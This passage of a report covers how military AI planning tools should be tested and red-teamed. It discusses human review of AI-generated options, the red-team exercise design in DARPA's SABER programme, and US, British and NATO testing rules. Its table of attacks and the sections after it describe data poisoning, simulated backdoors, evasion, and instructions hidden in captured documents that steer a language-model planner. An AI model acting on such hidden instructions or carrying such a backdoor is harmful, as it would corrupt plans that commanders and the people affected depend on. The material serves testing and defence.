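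If a third of the options contain planted errors, officers will soon become suspicious and catch more than they would in normal work. With errors in only 5% of options, 20 staffs that each reviewed 40 options would see 40 errors in total. If they caught 28, the catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 83%. The correct interval would be somewhat wider because errors reviewed by the same staff are not independent.

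### What to measure

A study that records only whether the tool helped would miss most of what it could reveal. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends taking several measurements at key points and recording how people use the AI. In that study, observers noticed that false details about laboratory equipment had confused the volunteers. CSIS also wants defence tests to measure how well a team's trust in the tool matches its reliability.

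| Measure | How to collect it | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan quality | Scores from judges who don't know which plans used AI | Faster plans may be worse |
| Total time | From receiving the order to approving the plan, including setup, checking and corrections | Generation may be a small part of the job |
| Errors caught | Planted errors found, and sound options wrongly rejected | A staff could catch every error by rejecting everything |
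| Workload | A questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, which covers mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration | A tired staff may perform well for an hour but not for a week |
| Performance after withdrawal | Remove the tool without warning during a later task | The network may fail in war, and unused skills fade |

The withdrawal test needs a comparison group that has never had the tool. If staffs score 80 with the tool and 60 after losing it, while staffs that always plan by hand score 70, the first group has probably lost ten points of skill by relying on the tool. Testers should repeat the comparison after several months, since most skills don't fade in a two-week trial.

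### Does checking cancel out the time saved?

Breaking Defense reported that in DASH-2, AI tools produced ten options in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. If an officer needed two minutes to check each AI option, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, and the staff with the tool would finish about four minutes later than the staff without it.

This comparison assumes that one officer does all the checking and that the human options need no further review. If a second officer shares the checking, the AI options are ready in about ten minutes. If the three human options also need two minutes of checking each, they take 22 minutes, and the tool is slightly faster even with one reviewer. The staff with the tool also has ten options instead of three, but that helps only if the extra ones are worth considering.

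Reviewers also miss some errors. Suppose 10% of the options are flawed, and reviewers catch 70% of the flawed ones and accept every sound one. Out of 100 options, they accept 90 sound ones and three flawed ones, so about 3% of the accepted plans are flawed (3/93). If they also reject 20% of the sound options, they accept 72 sound ones and the same three flawed ones, and the share rises to 4% (3/75). Reviewers who reject more sound options without catching more flawed ones therefore discard good plans and make the accepted ones slightly worse on average.

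A staff can save time by checking only the three options the tool ranks highest, which takes six minutes. If the commander may choose only from those three, no unchecked plan will go ahead. But this is safe only if the tool usually ranks a good option near the top and flawed options aren't concentrated there. A tool that ignores the weather may give its highest scores to plans that the weather makes impossible. If 40% of the options ranked in the top three are flawed and reviewers again catch 70% of those, about one in six accepted plans is flawed (12/72).

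The top three options may also share a flaw, such as reliance on the same outdated map, which could leave the commander without a sound choice. Before allowing the shortcut, testers should have experts check all ten options for a sample of missions, and record how often the top three include one of the best options and how often they are flawed.

### Does a human in the loop make an unreliable tool acceptable?

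Vendors and officials often answer worries about reliability by saying that a human will approve every decision. This can be a good argument. If staffs working by hand approve flawed plans 8% of the time, and staffs checking an unreliable tool do so 3% of the time, the force should prefer the tool, other things being equal. But the argument depends on how many errors the human catches, and to catch them dependably the human needs time, information, skill and authority. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

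The officer needs enough time to check each plan, even on the busiest night. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review of earlier research, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they are mentally overloaded. Testers should therefore measure the catch rate at the pace the headquarters expects in war.

To catch flawed plans, the officer needs evidence that doesn't come from the tool, such as a separate weather forecast or a recent photograph. The physicians' trouble with supporting sources suggests that more explanation from the tool is a poor substitute. If a third of the flawed plans depend on data the officer can't check independently, a 70% catch rate falls to about 47%, and the share of accepted plans that are flawed rises from about 3% to nearly 6%.

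Chapa and Cantu found that officers were more likely to use the language model outside their own speciality. An artillery officer who had to plan supplies, for example, was much keener to use it. Such an officer needs more help but is also less able to recognise a bad answer. Training can improve some checking skills. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 32 analysts in which training made them better at telling real images from AI-generated ones. A force would have to test separately whether similar training helps officers find an error in a tanker schedule.

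The officer must have the authority to reject a plan or stop using the tool, even if this delays a strike. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures can instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with the organisation rather than the operator. The headquarters also needs a workable fallback, because an officer will find it hard to reject the only plan available. To test whether the officer can use this authority in practice, testers can plant a serious error shortly before a deadline and see whether the officer stops the plan and whether the commander accepts the delay.

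If a headquarters can't provide all four, it should not rely on the catch rate from a test in which reviewers had them. For errors that its officers have no realistic way to catch, the tool has to meet the required error limit on its own.

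## How should a red team test a planning tool?

A red team should attack a planning tool as a specific enemy would. It should target the data, the connected programs and the staff as well as the language model, then attack again after the vendor has made repairs. No armed force appears to have published the results of such an exercise on a planning tool. The nearest public evidence comes from a Pentagon pilot with medical chatbots and a research programme on self-driving military vehicles. Figures in the examples are again invented unless a source is given.

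### Why finding failures doesn't give a failure rate

Suppose a red team makes 400 attempts to get a bad plan out of the strike planner and succeeds 12 times. That is a 3% success rate, but officers in normal use aren't trying to break the planner, so they might see such failures far less often. An enemy might cause them far more often, because if one of the 12 tricks works every time, the enemy will keep using it.

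The exercise establishes that the failures exist and roughly how hard they were to find. If two officers with no special access found a flaw in an afternoon, the force should fix it before anyone relies on the planner. A flaw that took five specialists three months and a stolen password to find is less urgent, although a major power could easily mount the same effort.

Ordinary reliability trials can miss such flaws. If one odd sentence in an intelligence report makes the planner drop a target, the planner could still succeed in 299 missions that lack the sentence, and so pass a test for 99% reliability. Once a red team has found the sentence, testers can insert it into 50 missions and measure how often the planner drops the target. The National Academies likewise note that routine testing can include threats that red teams have found.

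### Four kinds of attack

| Attack | What the enemy does | Possible effect on the strike planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned data | Corrupts the material a model learns from, or the records it later consults | Poor plans for one region and normal plans everywhere else |
| Evasion | Changes how an object looks to a sensor so that a model misclassifies it | A real launcher never reaches the target list |
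| Hidden instructions | Puts text in a document that a language model may treat as an order | The planner leaves out a target or favours one route |
| Extraction | Gets the tool to reveal confidential material, or copies a model by questioning it | The enemy learns tomorrow's targets and moves them |

A model trained on poisoned data can still pass a field test. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for bids, describes an attacker who gets into a store of training data and makes a model worse in one environment, while it still performs well on test ranges. A force that keeps retraining its models on new field data gives the enemy repeated chances to do this. The National Academies warn that corrupted new data could significantly reduce performance, and that the problem is worst when nobody detects it. Testers should therefore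 check the monitoring software as well as the model. They can give a model a simulated backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it fail, and see whether the software detects it.

Unlike the inflatable decoys discussed earlier, evasion may fool only the software. An officer might spot the launcher at once in the same photograph, but she will not look at the photograph if the tool has already labeled it "empty".

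Hidden instructions are a particular problem for language models, which receive their instructions and source material as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. A planner has to read captured documents, intercepted messages and reports from unvetted sources, so the enemy can write part of its input. The damage depends on what else the planner can do. An officer may catch a bad draft if the planner only drafts text, but if it can also send messages or change the target database, the harm may happen before anyone reads its output. An Army official looking for AI agents to defend networks made a similar point in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), warning that vulnerable agents would give adversaries more ways in.

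### Setting up the exercise

Organisers start by describing the attacker's access, knowledge and resources. A foreign intelligence service might be able to slip a document into a shared feed, know which language model the planner uses, and assign twenty people to the job for a year. A disgruntled clerk in the headquarters has a login and some spare time.

Giving the team too much access or too little can mislead the buyer. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), attacks on AI may work less well in war because researchers have mostly demonstrated them in laboratories, where they had complete control of the data and could see the model's inner workings. But a team that starts with no access could spend two weeks trying to enter the network and never test the planner. Cybersecurity testers in the US military deal with this by running a cooperative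 assessment first and then an adversarial one. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, proposes the same sequence for AI. With the strike planner, the team might spend a week listing weaknesses with the vendor's help, then two weeks testing which ones it can reach from outside.

The next decision is which parts the team may attack. Lt. Col. Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's manager, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people have concentrated too much on the model. His slides mark eight points of attack on a typical system, including the surroundings its sensors observe, the database, the training process and the model in use. For the strike planner, the list should include the intelligence and maintenance feeds, the document library, the language model, the software that checks fuel and range,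 the screen and the officers. A message that seems to come from the commander might persuade a tired night shift to skip the weather check, and no test of the software would reveal that weakness.

If organisers exclude a type of attack from the red team's test, they should say who will test it instead. SABER's red team may corrupt a vehicle's AI so that it steers badly, but may not take over the steering directly, because the programme studies weaknesses specific to AI. That limit is sensible for research, but a headquarters would also lose its planner if an ordinary cyberattack wiped the server. A buyer who adopts the same limit therefore needs a second team to test ordinary cyberattacks.

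The organisers then choose which harms the team should try to cause, and can take these from the use-case assessment. If the harms aren't chosen in advance, a team tends to collect the failures that are easiest to produce, such as getting the tool to be rude. Each harm needs a definition of success, for example that the commander approves a plan that omits a listed target and no officer notices.

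The rules should keep the exercise away from real operations. The team can work on an isolated copy of the tool with invented targets, and one named person should be able to stop the exercise. The rules also need to cover how the findings are handled, since an enemy could use a full list of successful attacks.

### Records, repair and retest

The team should log every attempt, including failures, with the version of the tool, the access used, the hours spent and whether an officer noticed. It should also measure how long recovery takes. At a 2022 workshop, an official from the Pentagon's AI office described a resilience test that covers diagnosing and recovering from attacks as well as resisting them, according to the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023).

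Because a language model can give different answers to the same question, the team should repeat each successful attack to see how often it works. An attack that works only 20% of the time is still dangerous if the enemy can try it every night. Over ten nights, it would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8^10), if the nights are independent.

Some repairs stop a whole class of attacks, not just the one the red team used. For example, if the vendor removes the planner's permission to change the target database, no hidden instruction can make the planner change it. A filter that blocks the red team's wording offers less protection, because the enemy may only have to rephrase the instruction.

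The retest should therefore include attacks the vendor hasn't seen. Suppose 20 attacks all worked before the repair and none works after it. If the team then writes 20 new attacks of the same kind and 11 get through, the repair is incomplete. Testers should also run some ordinary missions, because a filter strict enough to stop all 40 attacks might also reject one in ten genuine intelligence reports.

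### Officers who play an informed enemy

An enemy can also exploit the plans a tool produces without attacking the software. To test for this, a force needs an operational red team of experienced officers who play an enemy commander, know that the headquarters uses the planner, and try to make its plans predictable or wasteful. These officers need skill in warfare more than in programming.

Organisers can vary what these officers know. One group might learn only that a planning tool is in use, a second might study two weeks of its plans, and a third might get a copy to practise on. The third case is plausible if the planner runs on a commercial language model that an enemy could rent. SABER's organisers also intend to give attackers different amounts of information to see how much it helps them, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)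 Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

To measure predictability, the team writes down before each mission which targets it expects the headquarters to strike first and from which direction. A judge compares the forecast with the plan. People have habits too, so the same team should forecast plans that staffs make by hand. If the team correctly forecasts 60% of the tool-assisted plans and 35% of the handmade ones, the tool has probably made the headquarters easier to predict.

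The red team can count waste just as easily. Suppose it switches on an old radar for ten minutes each evening, and the tool diverts four of the twelve aircraft to deal with it. An enemy could tie up a third of the force this way using only a little diesel. If staffs planning by hand divert only one aircraft, the team can attribute the other three diversions to the tool.

After each round, the headquarters should be free to adapt, for instance by randomly choosing its second-best option some of the time. The red team then plays again.

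No public account of an exercise like this seems to exist. The closest thing is a proposal, reported by Defense One (2021), from Rena DeHenre, an Air Force intelligence officer who wanted experienced operators to attack AI tools as an adversary would. She was mainly concerned with vulnerabilities in the algorithms. The gap is odd, since the exercise needs little more than a copy of the tool, a wargame and a few good officers with time to study.

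### The Pentagon's crowdsourced pilot

A red team can also recruit a large group of testers. The Pentagon's AI office and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a pilot in which more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military health system volunteered to probe three well-known language models, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025). They used invented patients to test how the models summarised clinical notes and gave medical advice. The organisers hid the models' identities to prevent bias.

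The pilot produced over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases, or about four per participant. Officials said some involved demographic bias but disclosed little else. They didn't report the number of attempts, so outsiders can't calculate how often the models failed. Eight hundred findings would be 40 per 100 conversations if each participant held ten conversations, but 4 per 100 if each held a hundred. The total also doesn't show which model did worst, how many findings were duplicates, or how many would have harmed a patient.

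The pilot's official lead said its purpose was to generate a mass of test data, raise issues and check possible remedies, according to CDO Magazine. It may have served that purpose well. A large group of working clinicians will think of situations that a handful of security specialists would miss, and a planning tool could benefit from similar testing by 200 staff officers with invented orders. But the participants had instructions to simulate realistic medical use, so they resembled a large group of critical users more than an enemy with months to prepare.

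The AI office planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and was writing a playbook so other parts of the department could run similar exercises. The findings will be less useful as a test once vendors have seen them.

### SABER

SABER, a programme DARPA announced in March 2025, aims to build a model red team for AI on the battlefield. The team combines physical tricks, attacks designed for AI, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings when the programme began, and the risks to military systems "remain largely unknown".

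The plan has two nine-month exercises, each with four week-long experiments. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a goal. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The team gets no passwords, ready-made backdoors or copies of the models beforehand. To set a baseline, it uses only existing tools in the first experiment, then adds newly developed ones in the other three.

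DARPA scores the team with a formula that rewards damage, speed and low cost:

effectiveness = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so it falls as the damage grows. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. Including time and cost is a good idea because they show how hard each failure was to cause.

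The choice of weights can determine whether an attack scores higher than doing nothing. With equal weights, an attack that halves the vehicle's speed (P = 0.5) with T = 0.4 and C = 0.3 scores 2.5. Doing nothing, which takes no time or money and leaves P at 1, scores 3. If damage gets a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the attack scores about 2.1 and doing nothing scores 1.25, which is the right order. DARPA's announcement doesn't specify the weights and allows them to differ between the two exercises.

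DARPA wants the score to rise 10% above the baseline by the second experiment, 20% by the third and 40% by the fourth. Some of any rise could come from practice, as in DASH-1, because by the fourth experiment the team will have attacked much the same system three times. Whatever the cause, DARPA expects a red team to become much more effective over eight months, so a military buyer that relies on a single early exercise is likely to underestimate what a patient enemy could do.

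No SABER results appear to be public. In May 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract that includes taking part in field tests. BAE Systems has a $3.9 million SABER contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. If the 24-month schedule began around the time of Kitware's announcement, the first exercise would end in about May 2027.

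Even good results from SABER will have limited value for planning tools, because it concentrates on AI that interprets sensor data and excludes generative AI. It will therefore reveal little about instructions hidden in documents. Bastian said that industry was already red-teaming language models but neglecting the older kinds of machine learning used in battlefield systems. But companies' tests of a general-purpose model don't cover a particular military's data feeds, databases and night-shift staff.

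### When the red team finds nothing

If a red team finds no flaws, the tool may be secure, or the team may have been weak, rushed or confined to the wrong parts of it. If a team has a 5% chance of finding a serious flaw on any given day, a five-day exercise will miss it 77% of the time (0.95^5), while a 60-day exercise will miss it about 5% of the time. The report should therefore state how many people tested the tool, for how long, and with what skills and access. "Six specialists with staff logins spent 60 days on version 4 and never managed to alter a plan" is useful evidence in a way that "the tool passed red-teaming", which is almost meaningless, is not.

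DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* says that the Pentagon needs more trained cyber red teams, and that its cyber test teams need more expertise in AI methods of attack and defence. Organisers can check a team's skill by secretly planting, say, ten flaws in a copy of the tool. If the team finds only four, it has probably missed many of the tool's real flaws too.

FAS recommends red-teaming before deployment, but vendors have reasons to narrow the scope. A vendor might exclude the document feed as the customer's responsibility, then truthfully report that the red team found no way to alter a plan. An independent team should answer to someone who loses nothing if the tool fails, choose its own attacks, and send its report to the buyer without the vendor's edits. The vendor's engineers can still help, since they know where the tool is weakest.

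Using two independent teams also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. If one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, the second team has found half of the first team's flaws. That suggests it has found about half of all the flaws, so the total is about 20. Together the teams have found 16, which leaves about four. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws, and the estimate covers only the parts of the tool that both were allowed to attack.

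## What testing do military rules require, and who can carry it out?

The Pentagon's detailed manual for operational tests of AI excludes generative AI, including the language models in most new planning tools. US law requires an independent operational test only for major programmes, and since January 2026 a Pentagon board has been able to waive requirements that aren't in law. The armed services have their own testing agencies, but the office that oversees them has lost most of its civilian posts. The figures for the strike planner are again invented.

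### The Pentagon's manual for testing AI

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) explains how to apply the Department of Defense's general instruction on operational testing to AI. Both documents took effect on the same day in December 2024. The table shows what the manual's main provisions would mean for the strike planner if the manual covered it.

| Subject of the test | What the manual lists | Example for the strike planner |
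| --- | --- | --- |
| The model by itself | Accuracy, security, bias and instability, including under attack | Give the model the same target list 20 times and compare the plans |
| The complete system | How the model works with other software, and what its errors would cause | Close a runway in the database and see whether the final plan avoids it |
| The human-machine team | Whether users can predict what the system will do and react when it does something unexpected | Make the planner drop a target and see whether the night shift notices |
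| Resistance to attack | Data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction | Feed the planner corrupted maintenance records |
| Performance after fielding | Changes in the data, automatic alerts, and a way to return to an earlier version | Restore last month's version after a bad update |

The manual's list of items for testing the integrated system is mandatory ("must include"), while its list for testing the model alone is optional ("may include"). This priority is sensible because a good model can still fail if it is badly connected to the rest of the tool. Test agencies must also withhold a set of scenarios from the developer. These must include cases unlike the training data and allow for false inputs, so that a tool can't pass by handling only clean, familiar problems.

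The provisions on trust are less demanding. Testers must evaluate "the existence of confidence between the user" and the system, but staff can become more confident while getting worse at spotting bad plans. The manual also requires testers to check whether users recognise unexpected behaviour, which comes closer to measuring calibrated trust. It lets each programme tailor performance measures to its own mission, so two programmes could follow the manual and set very different standards.

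Testers also need information from the developer. Under the manual, test agencies work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them access to the training data, the developer's computing environment and the model's parameters (the numbers it acquires during training). An armed force that pays a company to build an image classifier can reasonably demand all of this, but a company that rents the same language model to millions of customers is unlikely to hand over its parameters and training data for one military contract. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but its developer may still keep the training data private.

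Most of the trials described in earlier sections need only the tool's inputs and outputs, so testers could run them without this access. But they would have more trouble explaining a failure or finding out whether a scenario resembled something in the training data.

The programme manager must set criteria for when to test again after fielding. The test strategy must include a plan for spotting changes in the design or the environment that call for more testing. For a language model, the criteria would have to specify which vendor updates require retesting. Testers could not keep up if every small update required a full field test, but if none did, the results would soon no longer apply to the version in use.

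### What the exclusion of generative AI means

The manual does not apply to generative AI, to reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) or to "other advanced types of AI". The department intends to update it once test procedures for them mature.

Suppose the strike planner uses an image classifier to find launchers in satellite photographs and a language model to write courses of action. The manual covers the classifier, which engineers trained on labelled examples, but not the language model. Testers would therefore have detailed rules for checking whether the classifier identifies launchers correctly, but no written rules for checking the language model's plans to attack them.

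The exclusion doesn't exempt the planner from operational testing. The department's general instruction still applies to the systems it covers, and a separate manual deals with software. But neither was written for a tool that can produce a sound plan on one run and a persuasive but unworkable one on the next.

The text is not entirely consistent about its scope. Test plans must account for hallucinations, which the glossary defines as nonsensical or unfaithful "generated content", but the list of attacks does not name hidden instructions, which mainly threaten language models.

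There was a reasonable case for waiting to set a binding rule. A rule based on the language models of 2024 could have forced testers to use poor methods for years, and the Department of Defense's online guide, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the methods and tools for testing AI as still emerging. However, procedures mature mainly through use, so testers will be slow to learn how to test generative planning tools if nobody has to test them.

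### What guidance covers generative AI instead?

In July 2026 the Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the December 2024 version with no amendment or replacement. The Pentagon test office has promised to overhaul its test policies and manuals, but the account of those plans in its March 2026 report gives no date for a rule on generative AI.

The department does have guidance on generative AI. Two days after the manual took effect, its AI office released a toolkit that helps units apply an earlier memo on managing the technology's risks, as described in CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). CDAO was the office's abbreviation until November 2026, when the office became the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

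A headquarters could use the toolkit to prepare a use-case assessment, but the toolkit does not replace a rule requiring a field test. GAO notes that the department's test policies are mandatory, while its test guidance is generally optional. Because the binding manual excludes planning tools based on language models, they are covered only by guidance that a programme may be free to ignore.

### Which tools need an independent test?

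In the United States, testing requirements depend largely on how the Department of Defense buys the tool. GAO describes four acquisition routes that matter for testing: major capability, middle tier, software and urgent capability. The legal requirements are strictest for major programmes, which must complete an operational test before going beyond low-rate production. By law, the Pentagon test office must also approve their operational test plans.

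The middle tier is the fast-track route for prototypes and rapid fielding. Its programmes don't count as major ones and fall outside the test office's formal mandate, though the office can choose to oversee them. In February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts (about 14%), according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), even though the office had received $10.6 million in the 2024 fiscal year specifically to expand this work. Its staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid some testing requirements, but they were describing a possibility, not a known case.

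Middle-tier programmes must still follow department policy, including the requirement for the operational demonstration described earlier and the AI manual, which applies to every route. The department can change or waive its own policies, but only Congress can change the law.

A planning tool bought as software will seldom be expensive enough to trigger the legal requirement. It may be even less clear which rules apply to an experimental tool. Thunderforge began with a prototype contract, and a staff that likes a prototype may keep using it even if it never becomes a formal programme. The manual assigns many of its duties to a programme manager, and it is unclear who would perform them in that case.

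Military staff may plan with AI models that nobody bought or tested for planning. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January includes GenAI.mil, a project to give leading AI models to the department's three million military and civilian personnel. An officer could use one of these general-purpose models as a planning tool by asking it for three ways to strike eight targets.

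Existing software can also take on planning work. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that every US combatant command uses Maven and that it has replaced several older systems. It is now used for logistics, force readiness and budget data. The Pentagon's AI chief said that the war with Iran had revealed a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. If Maven is used for that planning, earlier tests of how well it finds objects in photographs will provide little evidence of whether its munitions plans are sound.

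When operational tests take place, the Army, Navy and Air Force usually run them through their own test agencies. These agencies are independent of the programmes they test, but they belong to the service that wants the equipment. The Pentagon test office is independent of both the programmes and the services, so weakening it gives the services more freedom to judge their own purchases.

### The Pentagon test office after the cuts

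On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate "non-statutory or redundant functions" and reduce its civilian workforce. GAO published how many civilian posts the office was authorised to have before and after the order.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
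| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The May column adds up to 89, but press accounts of the same GAO review give 126 authorised posts. The missing 37 may have belonged to units the reorganisation abolished. One of these units had handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Defense News, so losing it could make it harder to write new rules for generative AI. The January total is about 64% below 126. The reorganisation plan also cut the office's budget by almost 80%, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

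The office had 265 programmes on its oversight list in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because the office decided that they no longer needed oversight. But the staff shrank faster than the list, so the number of programmes for each authorised civilian post rose from about two before the order to nearly four in January 2026. The number per assessor is higher, because some of the posts are administrative.

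The assessors told GAO they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They mentioned a particular gap in electronic warfare, which matters for a planning tool that has to work while the enemy jams its data. They also said the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A stopped support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made classified work harder to oversee.

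The department expected the changes to save $300 million a year. Hegseth said in his order, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed delivery of the best systems. He may have been partly right, since GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes. Only 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time, so the number of employees fell by less than the number of posts.

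GAO warned of a risk, but its review did not identify a faulty system that reached troops because of the cuts. This is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer assessors will also document fewer faults. Congress asked the test office to report on how the reorganisation had affected its work, but the office missed the deadline and still had not submitted the report in May 2026.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) contains little about planning tools. Its introduction discusses AI in general terms, as a technology that testers must keep up with. The table of contents lists conventional command software among the department-wide and Army programmes, but no programme in those lists has a name that suggests an AI planning tool.

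Some of the office's plans could still help. It wants to build diagnostics into software to catch problems early, and to measure users' workload, fatigue and frustration. It also wants to reduce or eliminate the traditional separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Combining data from all three could save time, as long as reports still distinguish a vendor's trial on prepared scenarios from a field test with an ordinary staff.

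### The 30-day target

The January strategy directs the AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be available to forces within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It applies directly to planning. One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.)

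A month is enough for some tests. In the earlier example, a model that summarised doctrine had to pass 29 trials without a failure, or about one a day. A model that proposed strike options had to pass 299, which would require about ten independent scenarios a day and experts to score the plans. The number of models adds to the work. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the department has increased the number of AI vendors it authorises for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each released three models a year, testers would have 24 a year to examine.

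A staff that waits a year for a new model may be working with a much worse one in the meantime, since GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4.1 at the planning problems discussed earlier. Hegseth has argued that barriers in testing are themselves "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He has a point if a test delays a better tool without revealing anything that would change the decision to use it.

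A headquarters could probably meet the 30-day target without rushing a new model into strike planning. The target applies to deploying the model, and the strategy does not require commanders to approve it for every use by then. Officers could start using the new model for summaries and keep the older, tested version for strike options, provided the vendor still runs it.

The strategy also has the AI office measure how quickly the leading projects deploy, how much people use AI systems, and how the systems affect missions. Usage and mission impact will largely determine future funding. Usage is a poor guide to reliability, because a staff that accepts every option without checking will use a planner heavily. Mission impact could be a much better measure if the department compares similar staffs with and without the tool.

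The strategy required the leading projects to hold initial demonstrations with users within six months, but set no deadline for an operational test. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the July deadline and has made no statement about the projects' status. They consider the policy of removing barriers long overdue, but criticize the department for not building up its ability to evaluate AI at the same pace.

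### The board that can waive testing rules

The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible blockers to rapid fielding. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements (those set by the department rather than by law). The board answers to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office also sets policy for developmental testing.

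For a major programme, the board can't waive the operational test that section 4171 requires or the test office's approval of the plan. For a smaller planning tool, almost every testing requirement described in this section comes from department policy, so the board could probably waive nearly all of them. Under the AI manual, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves exceptions for systems on the oversight list. The strategy doesn't cover cases where the Director refuses an exception that the board wants to grant.

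The board might reasonably waive a requirement for a vendor's training data, for example, if testers can get what they need from trials of the finished tool. Waiving the trials themselves would be much riskier. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers or the evidence for them, so outsiders may be unable to tell which kind it has granted.

The board is part of a wider policy. In November 2025, Hegseth ordered a reform of defence acquisition that included reducing test oversight and streamlining test requirements, according to GAO. In a speech quoted by Defense News, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." But the two risks are hard to separate for a planning tool, because if the department skips a test and buys an unreliable planner, the staff who use it in war bear the risk.

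### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI, but also to make sure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions.

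The memorandum's most relevant order gave the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Two White House officials review the methods before any publication, and some may be classified. The methods could help fill the gap left by the manual, but the memorandum does not give the Pentagon test office a role in writing them.

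It also calls for a plan for computing resources that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. This requirement would be very useful to testers, who need to know when a change has made their earlier results less reliable.

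The one-month deadline for new models comes from the January strategy, although Kane and Chaudhry attribute it to NSPM-11. The memorandum gives agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures so that they can adopt advanced models quickly. Kane and Chaudhry also criticise it for not naming an office responsible for assurance. It does assign the job of writing test methods, but doesn't specify who must test a particular tool before a headquarters uses it.

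The memorandum gave the department 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned Hegseth that a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. A tool that only drafts options for human staff would probably fall outside the directive, but this is less clear for a tool that could send its chosen plan directly to armed drones.

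### Rules in Britain and NATO

British rules depend less than American ones on how the government buys a system. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, makes senior officers in the main parts of the ministry responsible for their organisations' use of AI. Project teams assess a system's risks throughout its life and refer more serious ones to more senior people. A cheap subscription to a planning tool could therefore need senior approval if its errors might kill civilians, whereas in the United States its low price would help to keep it outside the legal requirement for an operational test.

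Under NATO's principles for responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, an AI application should also have a well-defined use case and be tested for safety, security and robustness within it. The principles leave certification to NATO's or each member's own procedures, so they don't specify who must approve a planning tool or how many trials it needs.

| | United States | Britain | NATO principles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
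| What mainly determines the scrutiny | The size of the programme and the acquisition route | The risk of the system | The intended use |
| Who decides | Acquisition officials, with the test office approving test plans for major programmes | Responsible senior officers, with serious risks going higher | NATO or national authorities |
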